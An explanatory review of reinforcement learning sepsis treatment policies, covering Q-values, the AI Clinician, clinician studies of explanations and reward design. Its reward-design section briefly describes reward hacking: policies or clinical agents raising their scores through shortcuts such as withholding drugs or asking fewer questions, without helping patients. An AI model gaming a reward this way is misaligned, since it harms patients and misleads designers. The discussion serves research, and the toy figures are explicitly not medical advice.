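# What clinicians and other experts need explained about a reinforcement learning policy

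## Learned treatment policies and what expected future reward means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience what to do in each situation. The program takes an action, the situation changes, and the program receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result as good or bad. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total reward. The method is best known from board games such as Go, where a program can lose repeatedly without harming anyone. Medical researchers cannot let a program experiment on patients in this way, so they mostly train it on hospital records, which show each patient's condition, what the clinicians gave, and what happened next.

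Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every condition a patient might be in. Most medical AI has the narrower job of estimating a diagnosis or a risk. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between asking what will happen and asking what should be done. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can check a diagnostic tool against a known or expert-labelled answer. A treatment recommendation has no such answer to check against, because the patient received one treatment and nobody observed what another would have done.

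Much of this work has been in intensive care because patients there generate dense records and need a new treatment decision every few hours. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning in intensive care. Sixteen of them were about drug doses, and several of those dealt with sepsis.

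Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. It accounts for about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026). Sepsis often lowers blood pressure. Clinicians can raise it with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, or with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels. Too much fluid may harm the organs, and nobody knows how much a given patient needs or when to start a vasopressor.

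Large trials have not settled the matter. HealthDay's *Restrictive, Liberal Fluid Strategies Yield Similar Outcomes for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) covers a trial of 1,563 patients in which one group received less fluid and earlier vasopressors, while the other received more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home. The 2026 international guideline advises fluids before vasopressors when low blood pressure persists, according to NEJM Clinician. It is just as unclear when to add vasopressin, one of the vasopressors. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) covers a trial of 3,959 patients with septic shock, in which 28-day mortality was 31.8% where hospitals added vasopressin early and 33.0% where they added it late.

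Near-equal averages like these could mean that the choice matters little, or that it matters a good deal but in opposite directions for different patients, so the effects cancel out. Developers of learned policies are betting that the second explanation is right.

### The terms and the formula

The state summarizes the patient's condition at one moment, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The action is what the clinician does next, such as giving a dose of norepinephrine. The patient then moves to a new state. The transition probability is the chance of reaching each possible new state, and Liu and colleagues liken it to a prognosis. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to an event. The policy links states to actions, much as a clinical protocol does, but it can distinguish hundreds of situations where a protocol might distinguish a handful.

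All this assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and the action, the earlier history makes no further difference to what comes next. Under this assumption, a patient who has already had four litres of fluid differs from one who has had none only if something in the state records it.

A course of treatment yields a sequence of rewards, r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The program's goal is to make their discounted sum, called the return, as large as possible on average:

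return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. At γ = 0.5, each additional time step of delay halves the reward's weight.

The Q-value is the expected return of a particular choice. For a state s, an action a and a policy π:

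Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s, taking a now, and following π from then on

Here E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. This average, the Q-value, is the "expected future reward" by which such a system ranks treatments. A single patient's actual reward may be higher or lower. The Q-value also depends on the policy that governs every later step, so its value for today's dose applies only if later treatment follows that policy.

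The same quantity has a second form, which Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, trace to an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Q(s′, π(s′))

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states the patient may move to next. A computer can therefore start from the outcomes and work backwards.

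Off-policy evaluation means estimating, from past records, how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used to treat them. Feature attribution means scoring how much each input, such as a lactate level, contributed to a model's output. SHAP is a common method.

### Building the AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in 2018 by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues. They used data from 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis at one teaching hospital in Boston, taking up to 72 hours of each, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after. They excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because those clinicians were no longer trying to prolong life, and treating their choices as if they were would have distorted the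 learned policy.

The team cut each record into 4-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, earlier illnesses, and fluids received. When a variable had several readings within a step, they averaged them (as with heart rate) or added them up (as with urine output). A twenty-minute drop in blood pressure can nearly disappear in a four-hour average. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the interval was "quite coarse" and defended it as a first compromise between the data available and the wish to follow sudden changes.

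The 48 variables can combine in so many ways that hardly any two patients match exactly, so the team then grouped similar 4-hour steps into states. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that treats each step as a point in space and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They chose 750 centres, each defining one state. With more than about a thousand, many states would have had too few examples to learn from. They added two more states for discharge and death.

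Patients clustered into the same state all receive the same recommendation, even if they differ in ways the clustering doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues list this lost detail among the system's limitations, since a real change in a patient may not move that patient to a new state.

The team defined 25 actions by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. For each treatment, level one was no dose, and the other four levels each covered a quarter of the doses that clinicians had actually given. For fluid, those four levels were up to 50 mL per four hours, 50 to 180 mL, 180 to 530 mL, and above 530 mL, so 600 mL and three litres fall in the same level. The actions do not include antibiotics, draining an abscess, or support for failing kidneys.

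The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If clinicians chose a certain dose pair 40 times in a certain state, and the patient was in a particular new state four hours later on 10 of those occasions, the estimated probability is 0.25. The team discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments that clinicians used with some regularity. This worked in part. According to Komorowski and colleagues, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but less often in the other 237.

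The only reward came at the end of a patient's record, and it was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The developers left blood pressure and urine output out of the reward because treatments that improve such readings have sometimes worsened survival. They set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99. An average record had about 14 steps, and a reward that many steps away still keeps about 87% of its value.

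With states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in place, the team could solve for the best policy by policy iteration. Yu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy, one random action per state.
2. Compute the Q-value of every action in every state, on the assumption that this policy governs all later steps.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the highest Q-value.
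4. Go back to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when step 3 no longer changes anything.

The result is a table with 750 rows, each containing one recommended dose pair. This policy is the best one for the model, which consists of the probabilities estimated from counts and the chosen rewards, so any error in either carries over into the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the counted probabilities by using the model to simulate 2.5 million patients treated as the clinicians had treated the real ones. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average length of stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. The fit is close, but it was tested only on the treatment pattern from which the probabilities came. A model can reproduce the average death rate under existing practice and still be wrong about what happens when treatment departs from it, for instance because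 clinicians gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways the 48 variables missed.

On average, the finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, in line with one side of the dispute over how to treat sepsis. In a second set of 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time. The claim that this would save lives rests on off-policy evaluation, whose reliability critics contest, and the developers called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Sivaraman and colleagues later showed a rebuilt version to 24 intensive care clinicians, many of whom accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another.

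### A worked example: 62 against 56

A much smaller model shows what a Q-value contains. All its numbers are fictitious, and they carry no medical advice.

A patient with sepsis has low blood pressure, and the clinician can give a vasopressor or fluid. Four hours later the patient will be either "stable" or "worse". The chance of being stable is 70% with the vasopressor and 60% with fluid. If clinicians follow the policy from then on, 90% of patients survive from the stable state and 60% from the worse state. Survival scores +100 and death −100, with no discounting (γ = 1).

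Working backwards, the stable state is worth 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (−100) = 80. The worse state is worth 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × (−100) = 20. Neither action earns anything at once, so each Q-value is simply a weighted average of 80 and 20:

- vasopressor: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62
- fluid: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56

The chances of survival follow in the same way.

| Treatment now | Chance of "stable" | Chance of "worse" | Chance of survival | Q-value |
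|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81 | 62 |
| Fluid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78 | 56 |

The policy recommends the vasopressor, because 62 is more than 56.

On a scale from −100 (certain death) to +100 (certain survival), without discounting, the Q-value equals 200 times the chance of survival, minus 100. A Q-value of 62 therefore means an 81% chance of survival, though a reader given no explanation will probably take it for 62%. Zero means even odds, and a gap of six points means a difference of three percentage points in survival. In the AI Clinician this conversion is only approximate, because a discount of 0.99 shrinks both the penalty for a death and the reward for a survival when they are far in the future.

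The example also shows how much a Q-value depends on what happens after the treatment. Suppose the hospital gets better at rescuing patients who deteriorate, and survival from the worse state rises from 60% to 75%. The value of that state then rises from 20 to 50. The vasopressor's Q-value rises to 71 and fluid's to 68, halving the gap between them, although both treatments affect the patient's blood pressure just as they did before. Fluid gains more because it leads to the worse state more often.

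Small gaps also occur outside toy models. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician often gave similar values to several treatments in the same state, with none valued far above the others. If the screen shows only the highest-valued treatment, clinicians can't tell whether it led by half a point or by forty.

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such recommendations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. A clinician treating this patient has reason to ask about all three.

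That clinician cannot tell from "62 against 56" alone what the designers counted. A survivor who walks home and a survivor who needs dialysis for life both score +100. The two numbers also do not separate the effect of the dose given now from the effect of everything the policy assumes will happen later, so they are a poor guide to which decisions deserve the most care. The Q-value would be 62 whether the probability of 0.7 was based on four thousand past patients or on eleven. The comparison also leaves out other reasonable treatments, such as a smaller dose of each. No single pair of Q-values can show whether patients would live longer if clinicians followed the policy in every state and at every step.

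## What intensive care clinicians asked when shown a learned policy

A statistician could identify the gaps in "62 against 56" from how a Q-value is calculated, but people who have to choose a dose may notice different ones. To find out, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on a newer edition of the same hospital database, with 18,143 sepsis patients, and showed its recommendations to 24 clinicians who treat sepsis in intensive care.

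Fifteen of the 24 clinicians were attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care. Six were advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners, and three were fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training. All worked in one academic hospital system in the eastern United States. They took part by video call and explained their reasoning aloud while making their choices, which gave the researchers 12.6 hours of speech to analyse alongside the choices.

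### The cases and the displays

Each clinician decided what to do for four real patients from the database. They could look through the patient's record up to the moment of decision. Then they chose whether to increase, decrease or leave unchanged the fluid, and did the same for the vasopressor. The amount of help on the screen grew from case to case:

1. no AI;
2. text only, a sentence stating the recommended doses;
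3. the sentence plus a feature attribution, a chart of the five variables that did most to place the patient in their state;
4. the sentence plus ranked alternatives, a chart of five dose pairs with the policy's value for each, coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen it.

The patients appeared in random order, but the researchers showed every participant the displays in this same sequence so that people could get used to the system gradually. Some of the difference between displays could therefore come from practice.

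They picked moments when the policy recommended a different strategy from the one past clinicians had most often chosen in that state. Explanations matter most in such cases, because clinicians don't need persuading to do what they already intended. The resulting agreement rates are a poor guide to agreement on an ordinary shift, when many recommendations would be uncontroversial.

### Higher ratings, much the same choices

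Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a 7-point scale when it came with the feature attribution than when it came with the text alone. On another 7-point scale, they rated the AI's contribution to their confidence in their own choice 1.08 points higher. The researchers found no statistically clear difference on either scale between the ranked alternatives and the text alone. When clinicians directly rated their confidence in their choice, the ratings were about the same for all four displays.

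Explanations also made the cases feel harder. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the ranked alternatives than with no AI, and 0.79 points more difficult with the feature attribution, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. One attending physician assumed a recommendation was based on central venous pressure (the blood pressure in the large veins near the heart), but then found urea on the chart instead. The physician reported spending extra mental energy guessing where the advice came from.

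Seeing the policy's recommendation barely changed clinicians' decisions. With no AI on the screen, their choices for both fluid and vasopressor matched what the policy would have recommended 33% of the time. When they saw the recommendation, their choices matched it about 42% of the time, whichever display they had. Each display covered 24 decisions, so this is a rise from eight matches to ten.

Even 42% overstates how much the policy influenced clinicians. In two of the four cases, it recommended exactly what most attending physicians chose without help. In the other two, it recommended something else, and clinicians adopted the whole recommendation in only six of roughly 36 decisions. So about four-fifths of the full matches were with advice that most attending physicians would have given anyway.

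The recommendations may still have had some effect. Clinicians agreed with the attending majority in 63% of decisions without the AI and in 50% with it, so some seem to have moved away from the usual treatment without adopting the policy's. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the difference led the researchers to check the transcripts for what clinicians had done instead.

### Negotiating over treatment, dose and timing

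The transcripts showed four patterns of behaviour. Seven participants ignored the recommendation, in that it never changed what they did, though it sometimes reassured or unsettled them. Three took either all of it or none, mostly taking it when they were unsure. Two relied on it for at least part of every decision. Both were attending physicians, which doesn't fit the common idea that novices are the ones who defer.

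The remaining twelve, half of the sample, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. They broke the recommendation into parts and judged each part separately. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they accepted the advice on one treatment and refused it on the other. One clinician accepted the advice to start a vasopressor, then looked at the record again, saw that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to add some.

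In 12 of the 36 decisions, the clinicians responded to the specific dose recommended. They usually rejected it, but one physician who already agreed about giving fluid was glad to let the system set the amount, because that left one fewer decision to make. Others changed the timing, including one who would give the fluid now and hold off on the vasopressor for a couple of hours to see whether the fluid had worked.

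These twelve clinicians were more willing to follow the recommendation when the patient looked stable. One preferred to try fluid but accepted a vasopressor because the choice seemed "a coin toss anyway". The recommendation had no influence on half of their decisions, but they still rated it more useful than the other participants did (4.6 points versus 2.8).

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate use, because these clinicians saw several plausible options and had specific reasons for overriding the advice. That seems right, but the screen may not show the value of the treatment such a clinician chooses. A Q-value applies to one pair of fluid and vasopressor doses over one 4-hour step, assuming the policy is followed afterwards. If a clinician gives the fluid and postpones the vasopressor, that plan may have no value on the screen,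 because the AI Clinician's 25 actions don't include giving fluid first and then a vasopressor two hours later if the pressure is still low.

A study with a much larger sample also found partial acceptance. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians decided how to treat complex sepsis cases. The advice came from a simpler model, which found the 100 most similar past situations and compared death rates under each treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among physicians deciding without advice.

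In another third of decisions, physicians chose a neighbouring plan, which matched the advice on one treatment and differed by one level on the other. The overall share was the same without advice, but the effect of advice depended on its quality, as judged from five specialists' ratings. When the advice was good, neighbouring choices fell from 48.7% without it to 21.3% with it. When the advice was poor, they rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant, so physicians did not adjust advice indiscriminately.

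### What the clinicians objected to

Eleven of the 24 participants in the 2023 study said they would next gather information that the system lacked. They wanted to examine the patient, use bedside ultrasound, or raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid would help. Several also wanted to know how ill the patient looked. One clinician thought it unfair to expect a reliable recommendation from an algorithm that lacked such findings. The policy cannot account for anything missing from the state, so clinicians need to know what is missing to judge when their own findings should override its advice. The study gave participants no bedside findings either, which may have made them more aware than usual of what the system lacked.

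Clinicians also objected to the doses. One fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which a physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines typically recommend starting with about 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, or 2,100 mL for a 70 kg patient. The levels each cover an equal share of past doses, and most 4-hour steps involve little fluid, so most levels are small. A clinician who doesn't know this will read 75 mL as an absurd clinical judgement.

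Participants had similar trouble with the 4-hour step. They found it reasonable for reviewing a patient's progress and for planning treatment in stable patients. But they were unwilling to commit for that long on riskier decisions, because in practice they give some fluid and reassess the patient within an hour or two.

Eight clinicians expected the system to follow the guidelines and recommend fluid before vasopressors. When it recommended starting a vasopressor in a patient whose blood pressure did not look low, one attending physician said they were "rapidly losing faith". Five participants also compared the recommendations with their own practice, and some of them assumed that the system had learned from colleagues less skilled than themselves.

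A policy can improve on usual practice only by departing from it. But clinicians can't tell whether a departure is an improvement or a modelling error unless they are shown a reason for it, or evidence that it has worked in similar patients.

Several participants said their trust would depend on evidence they read before using the tool. Some wanted a randomized trial, and one mentioned publication in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Others would have accepted data showing that patients did better when clinicians followed the tool's advice. One physician suggested testing whether the system agreed with that physician's own decisions 95% of the time. A system could pass this test by copying the physician's decisions, including any mistakes, so passing would be better evidence of convenience than of benefit. Participants agreed that even good evidence about the system as a whole would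 not replace their judgement in a particular case.

### Why low urea does not explain fluids

One attending physician looked at a feature attribution and asked why low urea would lead to fluids and not to vasopressors. The kidneys clear urea, a waste product, from the blood. A high level can be a sign of dehydration, so a low level seems an odd reason to give fluid. The physician found no answer and went against the recommendation.

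The chart could not have supplied one. For each of the 750 states, the researchers had trained a classifier, a program that estimates from a patient's measurements whether the patient belongs to that state. They then applied SHAP to the classifier. For a patient with measurements x and a state k, SHAP splits the classifier's score into contributions from the individual variables:

fₖ(x) = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

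Here fₖ(x) is the score for belonging to state k, and φᵢ is the contribution of variable i, such as urea. The formula contains no treatment, reward or outcome. Those enter only afterwards, when the program looks up the treatment for state k. The physician was asking about a different quantity:

Q(k, fluid) − Q(k, vasopressor)

This difference depends on what happened to past patients in state k after each treatment, and on the scores the designers gave survival and death. If the designers had swapped the signs by mistake, so that death scored +100 and survival −100, the policy would recommend the treatments with the worst predicted survival. The chart would still show low urea with a bar of the same length, because the clustering never used the reward.

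Applying SHAP to the difference between two Q-values would at least explain the right quantity. But it would still reduce everything that might happen over the following days to one score per laboratory value, and Perera and colleagues say that SHAP and similar techniques capture long-term dependencies poorly. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledged that their chart covered only one part of the model. They had avoided methods made for reinforcement learning because these require either training the policy differently or having an accurate model of how patients change over time.

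The unchanged agreement rate is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the feature attribution chart did not explain the recommendation itself. The chart also raised clinicians' reported confidence by 1.08 points, which suggests that a display can reassure people without giving them any reason to think the treatment is right.

### What clinicians ask of other decision aids

Feature attribution has a better record with predictive tools. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a triage score that put an apparently well patient in a high-risk group.

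These clinicians wanted to know which variables the prediction was based on, which recent changes in the patient had driven it, how certain it was, and when the tool lacked part of a patient's history. They did not expect perfect accuracy, and could accept a weakness if they understood the reason for it. They wanted explanations partly so that they could justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They had little interest in examples of similar past patients when under time pressure, although some were curious about what others had done in such cases and how it turned out.

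After an alarm, the obvious next step is to check the patient, and a list of variables shows the clinician where to look. To judge a treatment recommendation, the clinician has to compare possible futures, and no single bedside reading can settle that comparison. Tonekaboni and colleagues cautioned that their findings might apply only in part to reinforcement learning. In addition, most of their participants already knew something about machine learning.

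Familiarity with a tool is also a much poorer substitute for an explanation when the tool recommends treatments than when it gives alerts. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed participants correct alerts for which two attribution methods gave different reasons. The disagreement did not trouble participants much as long as the alert was right, and explanations mattered less to them as they became familiar with a tool. Clinicians find out within hours whether an alert was right, but after following a treatment recommendation they never see what the other treatment would have done.

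Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the treatment question in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then gave 25 fellows complex sepsis cases along with various pieces of information from a similar-patients model. The features that a patient shared with similar patients had no visible influence on anyone's reasoning, but unusual features had some. When the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, four of the five fellows who saw it looked for further evidence about the heart.

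When choosing a treatment, fellows most wanted what one of them called "true data", meaning concrete figures on how identifiable groups of similar patients had fared under each plan. They complained when the display listed options that no reasonable doctor would choose, or had too few similar patients to show a result for the plan they favoured. They disagreed about which outcome to focus on. One thought only survival mattered at that point, while another thought mainly about how to get patients off vasopressors.

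Which options the screen shows can influence a clinician's decision. In one case, 12 of the 19 fellows whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with only one of the six fellows who had no display.

Clinicians also disagree about how many options they want to see. Some fellows found it reassuring that several treatments had similar predicted outcomes, because it left them free to follow their usual practice. In the experiment with 228 physicians, several who saw more than one option disliked it, and one found it frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Another 23 physicians, many of whom had seen only a list of treatments to avoid, said they would rather know what to do. The AI Clinician often assigns similar values to different treatments, so clinicians will disagree about any display of its alternatives.

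### The needs these studies support

Clinicians voiced most of the needs in the table below, and researchers supplied the others. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), Chang, Adam and colleagues describe the difficulty of specifying a reward as an obstacle to reinforcement learning in health care, and try to infer clinicians' goals from the treatments they gave. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects explanation with credit assignment, which means working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the result. Sivaraman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a display should project how the patient would fare under different sequences of treatment.

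No clinician in the findings described here asked how the reward weighted one outcome against another, or which of a patient's earlier treatments was responsible for the outcome. This is weak evidence that they don't need to know, because people seldom ask about parts of a system they have never heard of. In the 2023 study, the researchers told clinicians that the system recommends doses to "optimize mortality", and the displays showed neither the reward nor the later decisions that each value assumed.

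| What needs explaining | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Whether patients do better when clinicians follow the policy | Clinicians (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) |
| Why this treatment and not another, especially against a guideline | Clinicians (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) |
| How realistic alternatives compare, including other doses and timings | Clinicians, who asked for comparisons and adjusted doses and timing themselves (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023; Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026) |
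| What the system did not know about the patient | Clinicians (Tonekaboni and colleagues; Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) |
| How certain the estimate is, and how many similar patients lie behind it | Clinicians (Tonekaboni and colleagues; Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026); the distinction between uncertainty in the model and in the data came from researchers |
| Which outcome the recommendation aims at | Clinicians, some of whom questioned mortality as the target (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026) |
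| How the reward weighs different outcomes | Researchers only (Chang and colleagues) |
| Which decisions in a sequence led to the outcome | Researchers only (*Causal Reinforcement Learning*) |
| How the patient would fare under each sequence of treatments | Researchers only (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) |

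## Whether the reward measures what clinicians want

A learned policy can maximize its reward and still be wrong for the patient. For example, the AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient survives to 90 days, so it doesn't reflect lasting harm to survivors.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) distinguishes this kind of omission, where the reward doesn't fully express what the designer wanted, from reward hacking. In reward hacking, the program scores highly without producing the result the score was meant to represent. The paper adds that a designer may understand the goal perfectly well in words and still be unable to tell whether a program trained on a given reward will achieve it.

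A rising score doesn't show that the reward measures what clinicians want. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) examines programs that gather evidence over several turns before making a clinical decision. Such a program can raise its average score by asking fewer questions or by choosing an aggressive action in every case, because these shortcuts work well enough on common cases.

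### What the designer has to choose

The designer has to decide which deaths count. Under a reward based on death in hospital, a patient who leaves for a hospice on Monday and dies on Thursday counts as a survivor, so the policy may favour whatever gets patients discharged sooner. A reward based on death within 90 days would include that death, but also deaths unrelated to intensive care.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, preferred to base the reward on deaths before discharge from intensive care rather than later deaths. They argue that a policy should be rewarded or penalized only for outcomes within its control. If it is penalized for a death 60 days after discharge, it may learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake.

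With enough data, deaths unrelated to the treatment shouldn't change the ranking of treatments, because they lower the value of every option by about the same amount. But when a state contains few patients, a handful of late deaths can occur by chance among those given one treatment and make it look worse. The longer endpoint is closer to what patients care about, but measuring it requires more patients.

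In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined a sepsis policy by picking out patients for whom a learned model recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. They compared each patient's simulated course with what had happened in hospital and found that the model was biased towards discharge. It predicted that patients would leave without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The reward can't be the only cause, since the model's transition probabilities must have allowed such discharges. But when a policy is rewarded when patients are alive at the end of the record, training will steer it towards errors of this kind, because they make survival look easy to achieve.

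The discount factor also has clinical consequences. The AI Clinician uses a discount factor of 0.99 per 4-hour step, so an immediate death scores −100 points and a death three days (18 steps) later scores −83. The policy therefore gains 17 points by postponing a death it can't prevent, about as much as it would gain by raising the chance of survival by 8.5 percentage points. For patients who survive, the policy scores higher when the record ends sooner.

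These figures depend on the length of the time step. Xu and colleagues used 1-hour steps, and at that length a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce an outcome three days away to 49% of its value instead of 83%.

A reward for survival comes only once per patient, so many designers add rewards at every step, often based on a severity score. One such score, SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), rates each of several organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher numbers for worse function.

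*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses a modified SOFA score as the reward for a sepsis policy, and measures the cardiovascular part by vasopressor use. This is a reasonable measure for a clinician reading the score, because patients on high doses are usually very ill. But a policy that sets the dose can improve this part of the score by withholding the drug. That may worsen the other organ scores, but later and less certainly. The paper adds a separate safety limit on lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, but the limit is 8.5 mmol/L, and clinicians start to worry at about 2.

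A reward for good blood pressure can favor treatment that doesn't help the patient. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reward of +1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. A policy can collect that reward at every step by giving enough vasopressor, even while the patient's organs are failing.

There is a mathematical way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a health score, Φ, and rewards only the change in it:

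added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

If γ is 1 and every final state has the same Φ, the added rewards over a whole course of treatment sum to an amount that depends only on the patient's starting state, so they can't favour one treatment over another. They only help the program learn faster.

Xu and colleagues point out that this guarantee is useful only if the original reward was right. If that reward counted only deaths, the best policy will still be judged on deaths alone. They therefore kept the form of the rule but gave up the guarantee, and added a penalty for each treatment. When two treatments have the same effect on the patient, the less invasive one earns the higher reward. The designer has to decide how large each penalty should be.

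### A flip point that clinicians can dispute

The fictitious example of the vasopressor (62 points) and fluid (56 points) can show what a cost does. Suppose the vasopressor causes lasting harm in 10% of patients and fluid in 4%, and that each case costs w points, whether or not the patient survives. The Q-values become:

- vasopressor: 62 − 0.10w
- fluid: 56 − 0.04w

The vasopressor now leads by 6 − 0.06w points. That lead disappears at w = 100, and above 100 the policy recommends fluid.

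| Cost of lasting harm (w) | Vasopressor | Fluid | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 56 | Vasopressor |
| 50 | 57 | 54 | Vasopressor |
| 100 | 52 | 52 | Either |
| 150 | 47 | 50 | Fluid |

Survival and death are 200 points apart, so w = 100 means lasting harm is half as bad as dying. Giving 1,000 people the vasopressor instead of fluid saves 30 more lives and causes 60 more cases of lasting harm. The vasopressor is the better choice only if two cases of lasting harm are less bad than one death.

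The flip point gives a clinician something to dispute, whereas the only possible objection to "62 against 56" is that the numbers seem wrong. The clinician doesn't need to choose an exact value for w, only to say whether it is above or below 100. A patient who dreads dependence more than death may put it well above 100.

The clinician can also dispute the harm rates. If the vasopressor harms 7% of patients instead of 10%, the flip point moves to 200, and the vasopressor remains the better choice unless lasting harm is as bad as death. The AI Clinician in effect sets w to 0.

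The calculation takes more work for a real policy because a new value of w also changes the best treatment at later steps. The designer has to solve for the whole policy again at each value.

### Penalties for unsafe doses in the AI Clinician

A group that included developers of the AI Clinician later had to choose a number of this kind. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions that they considered clearly dangerous. They then counted how often clinicians had made each one when the situation arose.

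| Situation | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor level | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 mmHg or less, and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | Highest fluid level | 37% |

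The team subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision and retrained the policy. They arrived at 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy's behaviour. Survival and death are 200 points apart in the reward, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The retrained policy should therefore still choose an unsafe dose if it predicts that the dose will improve the chance of survival by more than about 15 percentage points. The team did not choose that trade-off on clinical grounds, and a clinician might want a very different one.

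The penalty had a small effect. Clinicians had made unsafe decisions at 2.2% of about 984,000 points in the records. The original policy would have made them at 2.0%, and the retrained one at 1.9%. Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but the original policy had already achieved about half of it. The penalty removed 1,150 of that policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations. One possible reason for the small effect is that patients just above and just below a blood pressure threshold can share a state, and therefore a dose.

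The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, and Festor and colleagues concluded that making the policy safer had reduced its performance only slightly. These two numbers can't support that conclusion, because only the second includes the penalties. The researchers acknowledge that the penalties alone would be expected to lower the value. The comparison doesn't show whether predicted survival rose, fell, or stayed the same.

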